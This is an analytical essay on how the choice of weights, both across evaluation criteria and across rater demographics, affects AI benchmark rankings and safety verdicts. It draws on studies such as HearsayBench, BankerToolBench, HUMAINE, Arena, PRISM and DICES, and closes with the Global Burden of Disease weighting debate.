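A weighted sum can't express a veto, and it can hide a complete failure on a critical criterion. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a short proof. For any critical criterion with weight *v* below 1, a system that scores 0 on that criterion and 1 on all the others totals 1 − *v*. A second system that scores *b* on every criterion totals *b*, so it loses to the first whenever *b* is between 0 and 1 − *v*.

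If harm avoidance has a weight of 0.4, for example, an assistant that always causes harm but is otherwise perfect scores 0.60 and beats an assistant that scores 0.55 on everything. Raising the weight makes this harder but can't prevent it unless harm avoidance gets all the weight. Lonkar concludes that a composite score can rank systems that have already met the safety requirements but shouldn't determine whether they meet them.

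Lonkar's alternative is a set of gates. A system passes only if its composite score is high enough and its error rate on every critical item is below a limit. Because a small test can miss rare errors, the comparison uses the upper end of a confidence interval for each error rate. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent cases, the upper limit at confidence level 1 − α is

U = 1 − α^(1/n).

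To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 2,995 cases without a single error. If there are ten such limits and the evaluator wants 95% confidence in all of them together, a standard correction raises this to about 5,296 cases for each. Similar cases provide less information than independent ones, so the evaluator usually needs even more. An evaluator who sets strict limits may therefore be unable to run enough cases to show that a system meets them. Lonkar's paper is theoretical and doesn't apply the gates to any real system.

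Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) keep harm out of the composite score in *HearsayBench* for a similar reason. They explain that including it would let fluent writing make up for unsafe advice. They wrote 400 messages from fictional people for whom the obvious advice is unavailable or dangerous, such as a trafficked child who would risk detention if she went to the police. A judge model scored 15 AI models' advice from 1 to 5. The composite combines understanding of the situation, feasibility of the advice, tone and honesty, with weights in the ratio 3:3:1:1. Physical and social harm have separate scores, where higher means safer.

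The results support the decision to leave safety out of the composite. Claude Opus 4.8 has a composite score of 3.99 and an average safety score of 2.86, while Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 has 3.60 and 3.06. If safety were included, it would need about 66% of the weight before Kimi scored higher overall. Few evaluators would give it that much, so the composite would still rank Claude above Kimi even though Claude's advice is less safe.

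However, Iranmanesh and colleagues don't set a limit on harm. A reader who looks only at the composite in effect gives harm a weight of zero. Setting a limit means choosing a cutoff on the safety scores, and moving that cutoff by a few tenths changes whether most of the leading models pass.

| Lowest acceptable average safety score | Models that pass, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| 2.8 | 8 |
| 2.9 | 5 |
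| 3.0 | 2 |
| 3.1 | 0 |

With a limit of 3.1, even GPT-6.1-Sol fails, although it has the highest composite and average safety scores. The evaluator would have to either approve nothing or lower the limit. Lonkar would forbid lowering it after the test, which prevents manipulation but doesn't help people agree on the limit. A cautious regulator and an aid organisation whose clients have no other source of help could reasonably choose different limits.

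People can also disagree about what the limit applies to. GPT-6.1-Sol and Kimi-K2.6 both average more than 3.0 on safety when physical and social harm are weighted equally. But GPT-6.1-Sol scores 3.48 on physical harm and only 2.68 on social harm, so its average hides a weakness in the way Lonkar's proof describes. If each score had to reach 3.0 separately, only Kimi-K2.6 would pass.

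## What happens when the weights on criteria change

Several teams have changed the weights in their own AI benchmarks and published the new rankings. In most cases, the leader stayed first and only a few closely scored pairs swapped places. This is reassuring only if the teams tried weights that people with different values would actually choose, and in some cases the published scores imply a reversal just outside the range tested. An early study, from 2024, drew 100,000 random weightings of individual benchmark items. More recent tests reweight whole criteria and use far fewer settings.

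### Rankings that barely moved

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 junior investment banking tasks, such as building a spreadsheet to value a company. Bankers wrote an average of 150 pass-or-fail checks per task, gave each one 1, 3, 5 or 10 points for importance, and sorted them into six categories. Lau and colleagues then tripled the weight of one category at a time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 stayed first in all six tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 swapped third and fourth places in four of them, but their original scores were already close, at 53.6% and 53.2%. Two other points scales, one flatter and one much steeper, changed no ranks, and counting every check equally swapped only one pair of models.

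The effect of tripling depends on how large the category was to begin with. If a category has a share *p* of the weight, its new share is

3p / (1 + 2p).

In a sample of 1,356 checks that Lau and colleagues used to test their automatic grader, 34% concerned presentation and only 0.8% concerned risk and compliance. If the weights matched those counts, tripling a category's weight would raise presentation to 61% of the total but risk and compliance to only 2.4%. Tripling is a demanding test for presentation, but we can learn little from it about how the models would rank for a bank's compliance officer, who might care most about risk disclosures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on risk and compliance, so it would probably come first if that category had enough weight.

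*StoreBench*, a test of AI shopkeepers, tried only two alternatives to its original weights. One raised the weight on reliability from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowered the weight on business results from 0.7 to 0.5. The other counted business results alone. Among the seven models, the top four and last place stayed the same under both alternatives, but GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash for fifth place when reliability counted more.

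Two alternative weightings are enough here, because changing the weights can reorder only one pair of models. Every model got full marks for continuity, the third component, and in 20 of the 21 pairs one model scores at least as high as the other on every component. Only Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol trade places when the weights change, because Gemini leads by 0.042 on business results and trails by 0.080 on reliability.

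The weight test left out the comparison between models and people, which is more fragile. Human experts scored 0.708, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.700. The experts were more reliable but had slightly worse business results. If continuity keeps its weight of 0.1, DeepSeek moves ahead once the weight on reliability falls below about 0.13. The choice of human attempts matters even more. The published average includes a few replacement attempts, two of them coached retries. Counting the earliest completed attempt at each task lowers the human score to 0.656, which puts DeepSeek ahead under the original weights.

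Zhang (2026), in *MEDEVOEVAL*, is the only one of these studies to cover the whole weight space. Four models acted as doctors in 80 simulated outpatient visits. A judge model scored their diagnosis, supporting evidence and management plan, with default weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Zhang then tested all 66 combinations of weights in steps of 0.1. In 60 of them, the ranking was GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3.5 and Qwen-Turbo. In the other six, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 swapped places. Kimi-K2.5 was also the judge, but other judges produced the same ranking under the default weights.

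The six exceptions are exactly the settings that give the management plan at least 80% of the weight. GLM-5 beats Kimi unless the plan's weight exceeds a cutoff somewhere between 70% and 80%, so Kimi wins in 4% to 9% of the triangle of possible weights. The 66 settings include the triangle's three corners, where a single criterion gets all the weight, so GLM-5 and Kimi each beat both Qwen models on every criterion.

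Zhang ran the same test on four versions of an AI doctor that differed in how much memory they kept from earlier cases. The version with the most memory beat the one with none under all 66 settings, but the full order of the four versions held under only 58. A full ranking depends on several comparisons, any of which can reverse, so a paper that reports only whether first place is stable may leave out much of what changed.

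### Reversals just outside the tested range

In Zhang's study, the same models mostly do well on all three clinical scores, but not on efficiency. A second score subtracts points for the number of actions the AI doctor takes, the number of medical tests it orders, and test requests that return nothing. Zhang tried five sets of weights on clinical quality and these penalties. GLM-5 ranked first under all five, but the order of the other three models changed under two of them.

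Qwen3.5 gives worse answers than GLM-5 but orders 0.9 tests per visit, compared with 2.2 for GLM-5 and 2.6 for Kimi. At a test weight of 0.3, the highest that Zhang tried, Qwen3.5 rises from third place to second. Based on the published averages, it would also overtake GLM-5 at about 0.33 if the other weights kept the same proportions. A clinic with little laboratory capacity could reasonably choose that weight, so GLM-5's first place is less secure than its five wins out of five suggest.

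There is a similar near miss in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, which ranks eight models by how readily they switch between reporting expert opinion and giving their own view when asked. Its score combines three measures:

- How much more first-person wording a model uses when asked for its own view, with a weight of 0.20.
- How many more of its sentences take a stance, with a weight of 0.50.
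- How much the meaning of its answer differs between a neutral question and a request for expert opinion, with a weight of 0.30.

A bonus for consistent opinions then multiplies the total. The designers tried ten scoring rules and concluded that the order of the top three is "an artefact of the weights". But DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed ahead of Gemma-3-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under every rule that combined the measures. Gemma ranked first only when the designers used one of the first two measures alone.

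All of those combined rules gave the third measure a weight of at least 0.20. DeepSeek leads Gemma only because of that measure, and the published scores imply that Gemma moves ahead once its weight falls below about 0.17, if the other two measures keep their relative weights. There is a good case for a weight that low, because the designers think they calculated the third measure from the wrong pair of questions and recommend recalculating it or reporting it separately. Without it, Gemma comes first. Even under the original weights, the top three scores are statistically tied, so the data don't support a clear winner.

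Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *AgentPulse*, scored 50 AI agents by weighting benchmark results at 0.35, user adoption at 0.25, online sentiment at 0.20 and the health of the software project behind each agent at 0.20. When they moved each weight by 10 percentage points and adjusted the others in proportion, no agent shifted by more than one rank.

A shift of one rank can still change which system comes first. Anthropic's Claude Code leads another coding agent, Cline, by 0.602 to 0.585. Based on the published scores, Cline would move ahead once adoption made up about 31% of the total weight. Gao and colleagues report that Claude Code always kept its lead among software engineering agents, but they rank Cline in a different category.

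A larger change in the weights changes the ranking much more. Gao and colleagues took the 11 agents with published results on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and compared their composite ranking with their ranking on the benchmark alone. The two rankings put 22 of the 55 pairs of agents in opposite orders. Cline rose from seventh on the benchmark to second on the composite, and Devin fell from third to ninth. Missing data explains part of the difference. Devin is a closed commercial product with no public adoption figures, so it scores zero for adoption however many people use it.

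A change of 10 points is small compared with real disagreements about priorities. The earlier formula for turning rankings into weights gives a criterion 0.52 if someone ranks it first of four and 0.06 if they rank it last. A test that covers both cases would have to move the weight by 46 points. Zhang's test of clinical scores was wide enough. The single-measure rules in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* and the benchmark-only ranking by Gao and colleagues also moved weights that far, and they reordered more pairs than the smaller changes did. But they gave one measure all the weight, which few people would choose. StoreBench's component scores make a wider test unnecessary.

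The designers of all five benchmarks also chose the alternative weights themselves, and none took them from people who disagreed with the original ones. They had some interest in finding their rankings stable. That doesn't make the results wrong, and several published enough detail for outsiders to find the weak points. Banking, shopkeeping and coding are also only loosely related to alignment. The *AI Safety Index*, where dominance settled most pairs, is closer to the subject but rates companies, not models.

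### Rankings that changed

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compares what clinicians like with what they consider safe. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 choices between pairs of answers from 13 models. They also rated answers from −2 to 2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities, using negative ratings for clinically serious problems. Clinicians preferred OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B most, but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were negative, compared with 7.2% for second-place Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for third-place DeepSeek-Chat.

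To make the ranking reflect safety, Elhassan and colleagues reversed a vote whenever a clinician had preferred one answer but rated the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy. They then recalculated the ranking. Several of the more cautious models moved up, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down.

This adjustment works more like a veto than a change of weights, because a one-point deficit on either criterion outweighs everything else the clinician liked about the answer. In the 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings, it would reverse at most about 6% of votes, because clinicians chose the less harmless answer only 4.0% of the time and the less accurate one 2.1% of the time. In another 42%, the two answers tied on harmlessness, and the adjustment changes those votes only if the answers differ on accuracy.

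The new order is hard to interpret because the models did not all answer the same questions. Some answered more of the difficult questions involving medical images. A model could fall in the ranking partly because its questions were harder, and no choice of weights can correct for that.

Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to the weights. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks that test whether models comply with harmful requests. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a method of scoring the answers. The researchers applied every scoring method to every set of prompts for 13 open models, then ranked the models by how often they gave unsafe answers. They left one scoring method out of the rankings because it marked nearly everything as unsafe.

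The top and bottom of the ranking changed little. Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest models, and two models whose makers had removed the tendency to refuse were always among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking moved much more, with WiroAI-Finance, a model adapted for finance, ranging over nine positions. Changing the scoring method generally affected the measured rate of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did, though only for 8 of the 13 models.

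These differences come from the benchmarks rather than from anyone's values, but they become a weighting problem when an evaluator averages several benchmarks. Gemma-2-IT would probably stay near the safe end under any such average, while WiroAI-Finance's rank could depend heavily on the weights. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. An evaluator therefore needs to justify the weights more carefully for a verdict about privacy than for one about fraud.

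### When criteria rise and fall together

Weights matter little when the criteria favour the same systems, and they decide the result when the criteria favour different ones. With two criteria, this relationship is exact. Kendall's τ is a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical and −1 when they are opposite. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that the two criteria put in opposite orders is

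(1 − τ) / 2.

When two criteria are combined, the order of a pair of systems depends on the weights only if the criteria rank the pair in opposite orders. In all other pairs, one system is better on both criteria. In StoreBench, business results and reliability give opposite orders for one pair of models in 21, so Kendall's τ is 0.90. If τ were 0, the order of half of all pairs would depend on the weights.

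The table counts the pairs that changed order in each test.

| Test | Systems | Change in weights | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | 9 | Any one category tripled | At most 1 of 36 |
| *StoreBench* | 7 | Reliability raised from 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 of 21 |
| Zhang, clinical scores | 4 | Management plan at least 0.8 | 1 of 6 |
| Zhang, with costs | 4 | Medical tests raised from 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 of 6 |
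| *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* | 8 | Other combinations of the three measures | At most 2 of 28 |
| *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* | 8 | Third measure only | 11 of 28 |
| Gao and colleagues | 11 | Benchmark results only | 22 of 55 |

The correlations between criteria explain the larger numbers. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, the first two measures have a rank correlation of 0.95, so moving weight from one to the other changes little. The third has correlations of only 0.10 and 0.17 with them, and using it alone reverses 11 pairs. Across the 50 agents that Gao and colleagues studied, benchmark results and adoption have a correlation of 0.05, so people who care about ability should expect to disagree often with people who care about popularity.

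As Sha and Zhao's leaderboard showed, correlations also depend on which systems are in the comparison. A pool that mixes strong and weak models makes most criteria look alike, because the strong models do better at nearly everything. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution and have correlation *r*, the two tests disagree on a share of pairs equal to

arccos(r) / π.

On the leaderboard's mathematics and reasoning tests, changing the weights can reverse the order of about 33% of pairs across all the models (*r* = 0.5) and 72% among the better-known ones (*r* = −0.64). Including many weak models in a weight test can therefore make the ranking look stable even if the order of the models people are choosing between depends heavily on the weights.

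Answer length matters too. Elhassan and colleagues found that for shorter answers, the models clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.62. For longer answers, the correlation was 0.01. An evaluator who tested only short answers could conclude that the relative weight of preference and accuracy hardly matters, which would be wrong for longer answers.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt treated each task in a benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate. They measured how much the models' rankings differed between tasks, and how much the overall ranking moved after changes that should be irrelevant. In a benchmark that combines rankings, one such change is adding a model other than the ones being compared. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven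 that combine rankings, larger differences between tasks were associated with a less stable overall ranking. Such differences also make a ranking sensitive to weights, although Zhang and Hardt did not test different values.

Their result is a reason to be wary of treating stability as a sign of quality. A designer can make a ranking more stable by removing the criteria that rank the systems differently from the rest. If the evaluator of assistants A and B dropped usefulness, A would win under every weighting, because it leads on both harm avoidance and even treatment. But the evaluation would no longer measure B's main advantage.

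Criteria that disagree can sometimes still be combined into a coherent ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a few reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows that the conditions can be satisfied for some restricted sets, and that real benchmarks sometimes meet the restrictions. One restriction is that the models can be placed along a single line so that, in every criterion's ranking, models on either side of the top-ranked one rank lower the further they are from it.

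Assistant A, the compromise assistant and B meet this condition if they are placed on the line in that order. On both harm avoidance and even treatment, A ranks first, the compromise assistant second and B third, and on usefulness the order is reversed. Majority votes between the criteria therefore can't produce a cycle, but the result still depends on the weights. If each criterion's vote counts in proportion to its weight, A comes first when usefulness has less than half the total weight, and B comes first when it has more. The compromise assistant comes second in both cases.

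## What happens when the weights on people change

Suppose 200 people compare assistants A and B. Half of them are under 35, and 65% of this younger half prefer B, compared with 40% of the older half. If every vote counts equally, B wins with 52.5%. But if only 30% of the people who will use the assistant are under 35, and the evaluator adjusts the votes to match, B gets 47.5% and A wins. The switching weight is 40%, because B wins whenever younger people's votes make up more than that share of the total weight.

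This adjustment moved 20 points of weight between two groups whose support for B differs by 25 points, so the result moved by 0.20 × 25 = 5 points. The same multiplication works for any two groups, which is why correcting a panel's make-up often changes little. A verdict that isn't close reverses only if the groups disagree sharply and the panel is badly out of proportion.

### How counting raters sets the weights

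A plain average weights each group by its share of the answers. To match a census instead, the evaluator multiplies each person's answer by

the group's share of the population / the group's share of the panel.

In the example, this is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 for younger people and 0.70/0.50 = 1.4 for older ones.

People also give different numbers of answers. If nobody corrects for this, someone who casts 50 votes counts ten times as much as someone who casts five. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, therefore average each person's answers first and apply the weights afterwards:

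result = Σ wᵢ × (average for person i) / Σ wᵢ.

They call the averaging step "one person, one voice". The weights wᵢ then correct for groups that are too large or too small.

The researchers who built DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings, aimed for roughly equal numbers of American raters in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity, according to *GRASP* (2023). This is a good way to learn what small groups think, but a plain average of the ratings gives those groups much more weight than their share of the population would.

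*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes a method called jury learning, in which the developer of a filter for toxic comments chooses which groups should count and gives each a relative weight. A model predicts how individual raters would label a comment, and the filter combines the predictions according to those weights. Because the weights are explicit, anyone can argue for different ones.

### Younger and older users

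*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports HUMAINE, a large test of how much groups of people differ. All three authors work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models that were current in mid-2025. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then chose a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower measures.

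The researchers recruited similar numbers of people for each of 22 strata, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. But someone recruited for an age stratum also has an ethnicity, so the totals by ethnicity were still uneven. In the part of the data that Khalaf and colleagues used to test their robust lotteries, one ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and another cast 1,392.

To correct for this, Petrova and colleagues estimated a baseline skill θ for each model and an adjustment *u* for each group, then combined them using census weights:

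skill = θ + (1/√3) × (Σ w·u over age groups + Σ w·u over ethnic groups + Σ w·u over political groups).

Anyone who prefers other weights can put them into this formula without collecting new votes.

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Chance accounts for some of these differences, because many of the lower-ranked models are statistically tied. But there are only three age groups, so each probably has more votes than most of the political or ethnic groups, and chance should affect its rankings less. The larger difference for age is therefore likely to be real.

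Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. This probability reflects uncertainty from the limited number of votes with the census weights held fixed, so it doesn't measure how likely Gemini would be to lead under other weights. For an app aimed at American students, an evaluator might reasonably count only younger Americans, who put Magistral first. Gemini led among older people in both countries, so it would probably lose first place overall only if the weights heavily favoured the young.

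The formula also adds up separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics. When Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on how often people declared a tie, combinations of two traits explained between 7% and 50% of the variation between groups. The highest figure, for politics and ethnicity in Britain, is partly due to tiny samples, such as 26 observations from Black supporters of the Reform UK party. Even so, a panel can weight older people and Black people correctly and still misrepresent older Black people.

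### Liking a model and judging it safe

HUMAINE provides much less evidence about alignment than about preference. People declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that open-ended conversation gives people little chance to judge safety. The topics support the second explanation. About 72% of conversations were requests for information, and the most common subjects were health, sports, technology and cooking. Apart from some of the health questions, few of these conversations would show how a model handles a dangerous request.

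Ties also make differences harder to detect. Suppose one model wins 60% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. With 10% ties its lead is 18 percentage points, but with 65% ties it is 7. An evaluator then needs about 2.6 times as many comparisons to detect the lead with the same confidence, and still more to detect it within each age group.

Magistral ranked in the top five overall but only 12th on trust, ethics and safety. Its popularity with young Americans is therefore poor evidence that they consider it well aligned, let alone that it is. Similarly, the clinicians in the study by Elhassan and colleagues preferred a model whose answers they often rated as harmful. An evaluator who reweights preference votes can see whose favourite model changes, but needs separate ratings to see whether anyone's judgment of safety changes.

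### Votes in 116 languages

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry method assumes a model's score is the same for every user. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on data from the Arena leaderboard (formerly LMArena). The data cover 52 models, with 89,193 votes for a winner and 19,375 ties.

They found that most of the votes cancel out, meaning that a vote for one model over another has a matching vote the other way. They put the share at nearly two-thirds in the abstract and at 72.28% in the text. Either figure may sound like a deep division among users, but it needn't be one. If the stronger model in a pair wins a share *p* of the votes, the share that cancels is

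2 × (1 − p).

The cancellation rate would be 72% if the stronger model won 64% of the votes in every pair, and two-thirds if it won 67%. Votes could split this way even if all users had the same tastes, as long as each model did better on some prompts than on others. Arena also tends to pair models of similar strength, which makes close results more common.

Moondra and colleagues also write that the top model on the Arena website would beat the fiftieth only 53% of the time, based on a gap of 50 points. On the scale they describe, a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, so a 50-point lead should mean winning 57% of the time.

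The differences between languages are better evidence of division. When the researchers ranked models separately for each language family, the top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average. xAI's Grok-4 was third overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic, Hausa and Somali.

Some of these rankings are based on very few votes. The researchers fitted a ranking for every group with at least 50 votes. In a group of 50, the average model appears about twice, so a model can drop to the bottom by losing its only two comparisons. The gaps between models' scores were much wider within languages than overall. The researchers interpret this as agreement among speakers of the same language, but small samples can also widen gaps. Random groups of votes had narrower gaps than language groups, which supports their interpretation if the random groups were equally small.

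They propose replacing the single overall ranking with a small portfolio of rankings. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the losing model at most a set chance of winning, apparently 35% for the headline result. Five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, while the single overall ranking covered 21%.

This comparison greatly exaggerates the benefit. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it, with no rule for choosing a ranking in advance. Five rankings that confidently ordered each pair of models by coin toss would cover 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, of the votes. A confident ranking and its reverse would cover all of them. At the 35% threshold, one of the paper's portfolios consists of rankings based on Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian questions about specialist subjects. An English speaker's vote counts as covered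 if the Thai ranking happens to match it, though an English speaker would have no reason to consult that ranking. A fairer test would assign each vote to a ranking beforehand, perhaps by language, and include only votes that weren't used to fit the rankings.

Moondra and colleagues also select portfolios of models. One portfolio of six covers 39% of votes, compared with 21% for the top six models in the overall ranking. This comparison is unreliable because the two lists evidently measure coverage differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first in both, but by itself it covers 16.2% of votes in one and 10.6% in the other.

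### Who takes part in choosing and training a model

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) provided early evidence that the choice of participants affects which model ranks highest. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated the responses. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7b was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7b was seven places higher among those in Africa.

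They then simulated letting different panels choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew a panel, found the model it rated highest on average, and checked how other people had rated that model. Panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited the American sample as a whole slightly better than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. An evaluator who looked only at the average would therefore have preferred the all-white panels, even though their choices left people who weren't white worse off.

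No panel could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a person's first choice out of four, compared with the 25% expected if people chose at random.

Sana and colleagues used the same dataset to test whether reweighting people changes what a model learns. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on the preferences of all 1,394 available raters, and another on the same preferences, weighted so that the raters resembled American adults. They trained a third only on the preferences of a panel of 145 people, drawn by lottery to match the American population on seven traits. The researchers then asked the models 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write, and used GPT-5.2 to rank the answers.

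The reweighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%), and the panel's model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time. Representation probably explains little of the panel model's larger gain, because both methods aim at the same balance between groups. Sana and colleagues prove that their weights give the same training objective as the average over all the panels the lottery could draw.

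The researchers drew only one panel, so the result may be partly due to luck. The panel's model also went through its small dataset about 20 times, while the unweighted model went through the full dataset twice. When the researchers shortened the panel model's training, it still came first, by a somewhat smaller margin. The panel matched American demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States.

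In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on the feedback of one group at a time. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then trained seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

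| Change in training | Quality scored | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female instead of male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| All ratings kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| Training on all toxicity ratings instead of no training | Toxicity | −0.242 |

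All three group effects were statistically significant but small. Switching from male to female raters changed toxicity by about a seventh as much as training on the ratings did. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made more than twice as much difference as the raters' gender. People within each group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters.

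The scores themselves depend on someone's values. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did, so they may have had a different idea of what emotional awareness involves. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by one standard. Liberal feedback produced more emotional awareness by that standard, but conservative raters might have scored the same models differently.

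### Reweighting safety ratings

DICES is better suited to questions about safety because everyone rated the same 350 conversations. Excluding 19 unreliable raters leaves 104 people's ratings of each conversation. According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), just over 60% of the 36,400 overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Each person answered 16 questions about a conversation, and a single answer indicating harm made their overall rating "unsafe", whatever their other answers, before any weights on people were applied.

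No published study seems to have recalculated the DICES verdicts with census weights, but the method would be simple. For each conversation, the weighted share of "unsafe" ratings lies between the lowest and highest shares in any group. If most people in every age group call a conversation unsafe, no weights on age groups can reverse the verdict, just as no weights on criteria can reverse dominance. If most people in some age groups call it unsafe and most in others don't, the verdict depends on the weights. The evaluator would have to repeat the check for ethnicity and gender, because a verdict that holds under every weighting by age can still change when ethnic groups are reweighted.

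Changing the weights on groups of raters would change few verdicts if the groups differ only slightly. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) studied ratings of images and found a 0.55 probability that a woman gives a higher harm score than a man, where 0.50 would mean no difference. Average agreement between raters was only 0.25, so people also disagreed widely within groups. Replacing some men with women on such a panel would mostly affect images that were already close to the cutoff for harmful.

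Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied which DICES ratings a majority vote discards. They trained a simple set of rules for each rater and each group to predict "unsafe" labels from features of the conversation, then compared the rules. Most groups had rules of their own that picked out conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

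In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The model replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to label this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the model suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled this unsafe, while raters with less education labelled it safe. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or education caused these differences.

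They suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This protects groups who see harm that others miss. But the added rules can't remove "unsafe" labels, so a group that finds AI systems too cautious would gain nothing.

### Different values, different prompts or poorer service

Two groups can favour different models without having different values. They may ask about different things, or a model may work worse in one group's language. The risk of mistaking either of these for a difference in values depends on whether everyone judged the same material.

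| Data | What people judged | Same material for every group? |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | Which model they preferred | No, people chose their own topics |
| Arena | Which response they preferred | No, people wrote their own prompts in their own languages |
| PRISM | How good each response was | Mostly not, but some opening prompts were nearly identical |
| Ali and colleagues | Toxicity, emotional awareness and other qualities | Yes, a shared pool |
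| DICES | Whether a conversation was safe | Yes |

Magistral's fall among older users might therefore reflect what they talked about. Petrova and colleagues used a model to label each conversation by subject and type of task, so someone could check whether the fall remains when younger and older people discuss the same subject. Kirk and colleagues did a limited version of this check. They identified groups of people who had opened with nearly the same prompt, such as seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Their ratings of the models still differed.

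Grok-4's last place in Afro-Asiatic languages may have nothing to do with values either. If it writes poor Arabic, an English speaker who read Arabic would mark it down too. An evaluator could test this by translating the same responses into Arabic and English and having speakers of each language rate them. If the two groups agreed, the original gap probably came from the quality of the model's Arabic, and the weight on Arabic speakers would matter only because a single ranking has to serve everyone. If they still disagreed, better Arabic would not resolve the disagreement, and someone would have to decide how much each group's view counts.

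Raters may also apply different standards because the evaluator told them to. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multi-country benchmark, raters judge whether a response encourages harm within the legal and social context of a particular country. Raters in India and Singapore could share personal values and still reach different verdicts because the laws differ.

Raters who read the same conversation under the same instructions may still disagree because the instructions are unclear. Oesterling and colleagues found that some DICES raters had marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the model's reply. Better instructions would fix that. Other raters objected when a model changed the subject instead of correcting the user, as in the flat-Earth conversation, and the safety policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough. A clearer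 policy could make the ratings agree, but its writers would have to side with either the Millennials or the older raters.

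## How to report a claim that rests on contested values

An evaluator who has tested a verdict under many weights still has to summarize it in a sentence or two, and most readers will see only that summary. Epidemiologists faced this problem long before AI developers did. In one prominent case, researchers ran a sensitivity analysis, found that a striking result depended heavily on their values, and left the headline unchanged.

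### The Global Burden of Disease study

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much healthy life people lose to each disease and injury, through early death and illness. Its first major report, in 1996, began its list of "startling" findings with the claim that psychiatric conditions caused almost 11% of the burden worldwide. In *Democratic Values*, the philosopher Schroeder shows that nearly half of this figure came from two value judgements.

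The researchers discounted the future, so a healthy year lost decades from now counted for less than one lost today. They also applied age weights, which made a year in the middle of life count for more than one in infancy or old age. Without discounting and age weights, the psychiatric share falls from 10.5% to 5.6%.

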